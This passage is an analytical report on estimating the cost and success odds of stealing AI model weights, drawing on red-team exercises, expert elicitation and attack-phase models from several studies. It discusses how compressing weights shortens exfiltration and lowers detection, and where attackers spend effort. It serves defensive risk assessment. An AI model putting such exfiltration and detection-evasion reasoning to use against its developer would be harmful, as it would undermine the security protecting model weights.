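A thief who needs two months to take out 100 GB would then go unnoticed 71% of the time, instead of 81%. One who needs 20 months to take out 1 TB would succeed 3% of the time, instead of 12%. Using the 14-day median for all attackers would cut the two-month figure to about 5%, so choosing the right group of attackers matters more than choosing between 10% and 16%.

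The 16% figure is probably too high for an average company facing spies, because it leaves out spies who were never found. A frontier developer that watches its checkpoint store closely might do better than 16%. An analyst could test a range of values to see whether the estimate changes much.

Incident records don't show the cost of failed attempts in the same way. Suppose each attempt to enter a company costs $50,000 and investigators see ten successful entries. The cost per success is $50,000 if no attempts failed, but $500,000 if another 90 did. Mandiant's cases begin with a successful intrusion, so they don't show which figure is right. A company's own logs of blocked attacks might help, though most of those attacks would probably be cheap and automated.

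State attackers' spending is just as hard to see. In an intrusion that lasts 122 days, two operators each paid $15,000 a month would cost $120,000, and 20 would cost $1.2 million, before counting tools. The victim's logs might show the same activity in either case, and they would contain even less evidence of the staff who built the tools or the years spent recruiting an insider.

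## Expert estimates combined phase by phase

When nobody can observe what a state spends on an attack, analysts can ask experts what each part would take and combine the answers. RAND's experts rated each attack separately, but two studies from 2025 combined phases. Google DeepMind estimated what each phase of some famous attacks would cost to repeat. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, estimated the chance of getting through each step and multiplied the probabilities. Neither study deals with model weights, but a developer could apply both methods to weight theft and replace some of the estimates with red-team results.

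### What it would cost to repeat 13 attacks

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) studied which parts of an attack AI might make cheaper. They analysed more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's records of past incidents. From these they chose seven kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks on unknown software flaws, favouring those that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI.

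Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for bottlenecks, the phases that cost attackers the most. Ten offensive security experts at Google each took two attacks from a list of 13, all from 2010 or later. For each phase, they estimated how many days a median Google security expert would need to repeat the work without AI, and what else the attacker would have to buy. They gave ranges and had a colleague review or compare the estimates. The researchers converted the days into money at a salary of $500,000, and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's resources.

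| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Weaponisation (building the tools) | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |
| Command and control (contact with hacked machines) | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives, such as stealing data | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |

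More than half of the resources went into the first two phases, which are mostly preparation. An assumed-breach exercise that starts from a foothold would cover roughly the last two rows, or about a quarter of the total. This split is approximate because some of the tools would also be useful after entry.

The $525,000 average in the last row comes almost entirely from SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage campaign that reached its victims through a software supplier. Without it, the average is $16,500. The seven averages add up to $837,000 with SolarWinds and $329,000 without it, so one phase of one attack changes the total by a factor of 2.5.

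Dropping SolarWinds as an outlier would exclude one of the attackers an AI developer most needs to consider, a patient state spying through a supplier. The sum is also questionable because the paper's wording suggests that each dollar average covers only the attacks in which that phase was a bottleneck. If so, the seven averages come from different sets of attacks, and adding them gives the cost of an attack that no expert considered.

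Rodriguez and colleagues also told the experts in detail what the attackers did and achieved in each attack. A thief facing a new target would have to pay for failed attempts too. The estimates are therefore closest to the plain sum, in which every phase works the first time.

A staged exercise could replace the estimated days and expenses with logged ones, measured on the developer's own systems. It would not show what a foreign state pays its staff. If staff were paid $180,000 a year instead of $500,000, the labour cost of every phase would fall by 64%, but each phase's share of the total would hardly change. The shares are more useful than the dollar figures when the attacker's wages are unknown.

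### What a sum hides

A bottleneck analysis can reveal a risk that total hours don't show. Suppose stealing the weights takes 440 hours of skilled work at each of two companies. At the first, the phases take 40, 200, 120 and 80 hours, as in the earlier example, with store access taking 120. At the second, store access takes 380 hours and each of the other three phases takes 20. An AI tool that cuts the work of store access by 90% would reduce the total to 332 hours at the first company and 98 at the second.

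The same analysis shows which estimates are worth checking. If a phase accounts for a share w of the total and its cost changes by a factor of k, the total changes by a factor of

1 + w(k − 1).

Using the cost shares from the Google study, doubling the cost of weaponisation raises the total by 36%, while doubling that of installation raises it by 3%. Even if the experts had underestimated the cost of installation by a factor of ten, correcting the error would raise the total by only 29%. A company with money for one exercise should usually spend it on a phase whose cost is both high and uncertain.

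However, a cheap phase can still have a large effect on the total if failing it sends the attacker back to the start. In the earlier worked example, transfer out costs $70,000 per try and succeeds 80% of the time. If better monitoring halves that chance, an attacker who can retry the phase pays 10% more for the whole theft ($975,000 instead of $887,500), while one who has to start again from outside pays twice as much ($3.9 million instead of $1.96 million). Transfer out accounts for less than 5% of expected spending in the restart case, so it would not count as a bottleneck under the 10% rule.

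Rodriguez and colleagues used their bottlenecks to choose tests for AI models. They proposed four measures of how much a model cuts the cost of a phase: its speed, its success rate, the expertise its user needs and how easily it can repeat the task on many targets. They then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges related to the bottlenecks, and it solved 11. It solved 40% of those on avoiding detection and attribution, but only about 6% of those on exploiting software flaws.

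Those scores are now far out of date, as the completed attacks on AISI's range show, but the method still applies to newer models. The hardest step is converting a score into a cost saving. A model that solves 40% of the challenges for a phase may not reduce the cost of that phase by 40%, because the unsolved challenges may account for most of the work. A developer could measure the saving by having comparable teams attempt the same phase with and without the model.

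### SaferAI's ransomware model

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks with and without help from AI. Each model estimates the expected yearly harm to victims, not the attacker's cost, by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The chance of success and the effort per attempt are the useful parts for costing a theft.

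The models take their steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics. Murray and colleagues left out tactics that could fail without ruining the attack, and tactics whose effect they had already counted elsewhere. In their most fully documented model, a criminal group of about ten people attacks a small or medium-sized business with ransomware. For each of the attack's five main technical steps, the table gives the chance of success without AI, and the chance of completing all five if that step always worked.

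| Step | Chance of success | Chance for all five if this step always worked |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 18% |
| Execution (running the attackers' programs) | 50% | 22% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 16% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 17% |
| Impact (encrypting the files) | 80% | 14% |

Multiplying the five chances gives 10.9%, and the model uses about 10% for the whole attack. Halving any of the five chances halves the result, whereas in a sum an expensive phase matters more than a cheap one. Small errors also compound, so if every estimate were 6% too high, the product would be 34% too high.

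The paper also estimates effort. It assumes that half of all attempts fail after one person-day, a quarter fail after five, and a quarter take ten and may succeed. The average attempt therefore takes

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.25 person-days.

With a 10% chance of success, the group spends an average of 42.5 person-days per success, including failed attempts, although a successful attack takes only ten. A staged exercise could replace the assumed effort with the hours each team spent before succeeding or giving up.

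### How the experts' answers became a range

The figures for attacks without AI came from incident reports, company statistics and the modellers' own reasoning, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. To estimate how AI would change the figures in the ransomware model, Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine took part. For each uncertain input, the experts considered AI systems at five levels of ability, defined by the hardest task a system could solve on a standard test. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. After discussing their reasons in a workshop, they answered again.

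Each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates in each round. For the other eight models, the researchers had a language model play five kinds of security expert, and one human expert looked for implausible answers.

A Monte Carlo simulation then drew a value for each input from the experts' ranges, calculated the result and repeated the process many times. Each run drew all its values from one expert's ranges, so if an expert was optimistic about several steps, the result reflected that.

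Averaging expert estimates at each step can give a much lower result than averaging each expert's overall estimate. Suppose one expert gives attackers an 80% chance of success at each of five steps and another gives them 40%. Averaging the experts at each step gives 60%, and a 7.8% chance of completing all five. Calculating each expert's total first gives 33% and 1%, which average to 17%, more than twice as high.

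The experts' estimates of how much AI would increase total harm could be more than ten times as high as the language model's. They disagreed mostly about quantities, such as the number of attackers. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average. The probabilities, which a cost estimate would use, are therefore more stable than the estimate of total harm, although this agreement doesn't show that either the experts or the language model are right.

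Murray and colleagues also found that fixing any one of the four main factors would leave much of the uncertainty. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

### Steps that depend on each other

Murray and colleagues allowed for dependence between steps by asking experts for the chance of success at each step given success at the previous one. An assumed-breach exercise measures the same kind of chance, so its results could directly replace an expert's estimate, provided the exercise's starting point resembles what a real attacker would have gained.

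The model records only success or failure, so it does not account for whether an earlier step set off alarms. Attack trees have the same limitation. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest modelling partial successes and failures in future. A staged exercise could help by running the movement phase twice, once with unsuspecting defenders and once after a staged alert.

The inputs can also depend on each other. The modellers calculated three estimates of the ransomware group's attempted attacks per year (150, 350 and 400) and settled on 200. They got the two higher estimates by working backwards from a number of successful attacks or ransoms, using the 10% chance of success. If new evidence raised that chance to 20%, the same reasoning would give 175 and 200. An analyst who updated the chance but not the number of attempts would double the expected number of successful attacks, even though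 the evidence on successes had not changed.

### Replacing estimates with red-team results

A single exercise should change an expert's estimate without replacing it. SaferAI represents uncertain probabilities with beta distributions, which make the update simple. If an analyst gives the 65% estimate for lateral movement as much weight as ten trials, it counts as 6.5 successes and 3.5 failures. One failed exercise lowers it to 6.5 / 11, or 59%, and the chance of completing all five steps falls from 10.9% to 9.9%.

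Repeated trials have a much larger effect. If AI agents attempted the same phase 50 times on a copy of the network and succeeded 20 times, the estimate would fall to 26.5 / 60, or 44%, and the chance of completing all five steps would fall to 7.4%. Giving the expert's estimate the weight of ten trials is a judgement. With a weight of two trials, a single failure would lower the estimate to 43%.

A developer could use red-team exercises to measure the chance of success, the hours of work and the defenders' response for each phase of weight theft. Experts would still have to estimate how a state's attackers differ from the red team, what tools they already have, how often an attacker could try again, and whether AI will have changed the figures by the time someone attacks.

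### An attacker who chooses each step

Both studies fix the steps in advance. A method called ADVISE instead simulates an attacker who decides what to do next as the attack unfolds. LeMay, Ford and colleagues designed it to help system architects compare security options (*Model-based Security Metrics using ADversary VIew Security Evaluation (ADVISE)*). Ford, Keefe and colleagues added it to Möbius, an existing modelling tool (*Implementing the ADVISE Security Modeling Formalism in Möbius*).

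The analyst first maps the possible steps and the access, knowledge and skill each requires. According to the lecture slides *Quantitative evaluation of dependability*, the simulated attacker then picks the most attractive next step. Attractiveness depends on cost, payoff and the chance of detection, weighted by the attacker's preferences. Sanders, one of the method's designers, contrasts this with an earlier approach in which the attacker chose a complete route at the start.

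The total cost depends partly on how much the attacker would lose if detected, as a simplified example with invented figures shows. An attacker with a foothold can phish an administrator for $20,000 with a 30% chance of detection, or wait for one to log in for $60,000 with a 2% chance. For a criminal group that would lose $50,000 if detected, the expected cost is $35,000 ($20,000 + $15,000) for phishing and $61,000 ($60,000 + $1,000) for waiting, so it phishes. For a state that would lose $1 million, the expected cost is $320,000 for phishing and $80,000 for waiting, so it waits. The state therefore spends three times as much as the criminal group on the same phase.

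A small change in one estimate can also make the total jump. If an expert lowers the estimated chance of detection for phishing from 30% to 7%, the state still waits and spends $60,000. At 5%, it switches to phishing and spends $20,000. An analyst should therefore check both how uncertain an estimate is and how close it is to the point where the attacker would switch.

A staged exercise could provide the costs and detection rates for ADVISE, but only for steps the team tried. The payoff of stolen weights and the attacker's fear of detection would still be matters of judgement. Both affect the result because they determine which of the measured costs the attacker would incur.

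### Models of weight theft

Of SaferAI's nine risk models, the one closest to weight theft describes a top-priority state operation to steal design files and source code from an aerospace company. Its estimates for AI-assisted attacks came from a language model rather than the nine human experts. The expected harm in this risk model was lower with the best AI at the time than with no AI. Murray and colleagues think this is partly because the language model's estimates included friction from AI tools, and partly because its ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the original estimates.

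The second reason can change a total even if every best guess stays the same. For quantities, SaferAI calculates the mean from a lowest value a, a best guess m and a highest value b as (a + 4m + b) / 6. With a best guess of 10, a range of 0 to 100 gives a mean of 23, while a range of 5 to 15 gives a mean of 10. Experts who revise an estimate for one phase should therefore explain any change to the range as well as to the best guess.

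Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, model only one phase of weight theft, the transfer of the weights out. They assume the attacker has already reached unencrypted weights on a server, and do not model how. They calculate how long the transfer takes and the chance that the attacker finishes undetected, given a fixed chance of detection each day. They do not estimate what the theft would cost.

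The results depend heavily on how much a thief can compress the weights before sending them. Compressing them more than is usual for running a model cuts the transfer from months to days, which also gives defenders much less time to notice it. A red team could measure the chance of detection by sending a harmless file, although the detection rate might not stay constant over a long transfer.

A limited search found no 2026 study that estimates the cost of all four phases. There is also no known theft to compare such an estimate with. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025.
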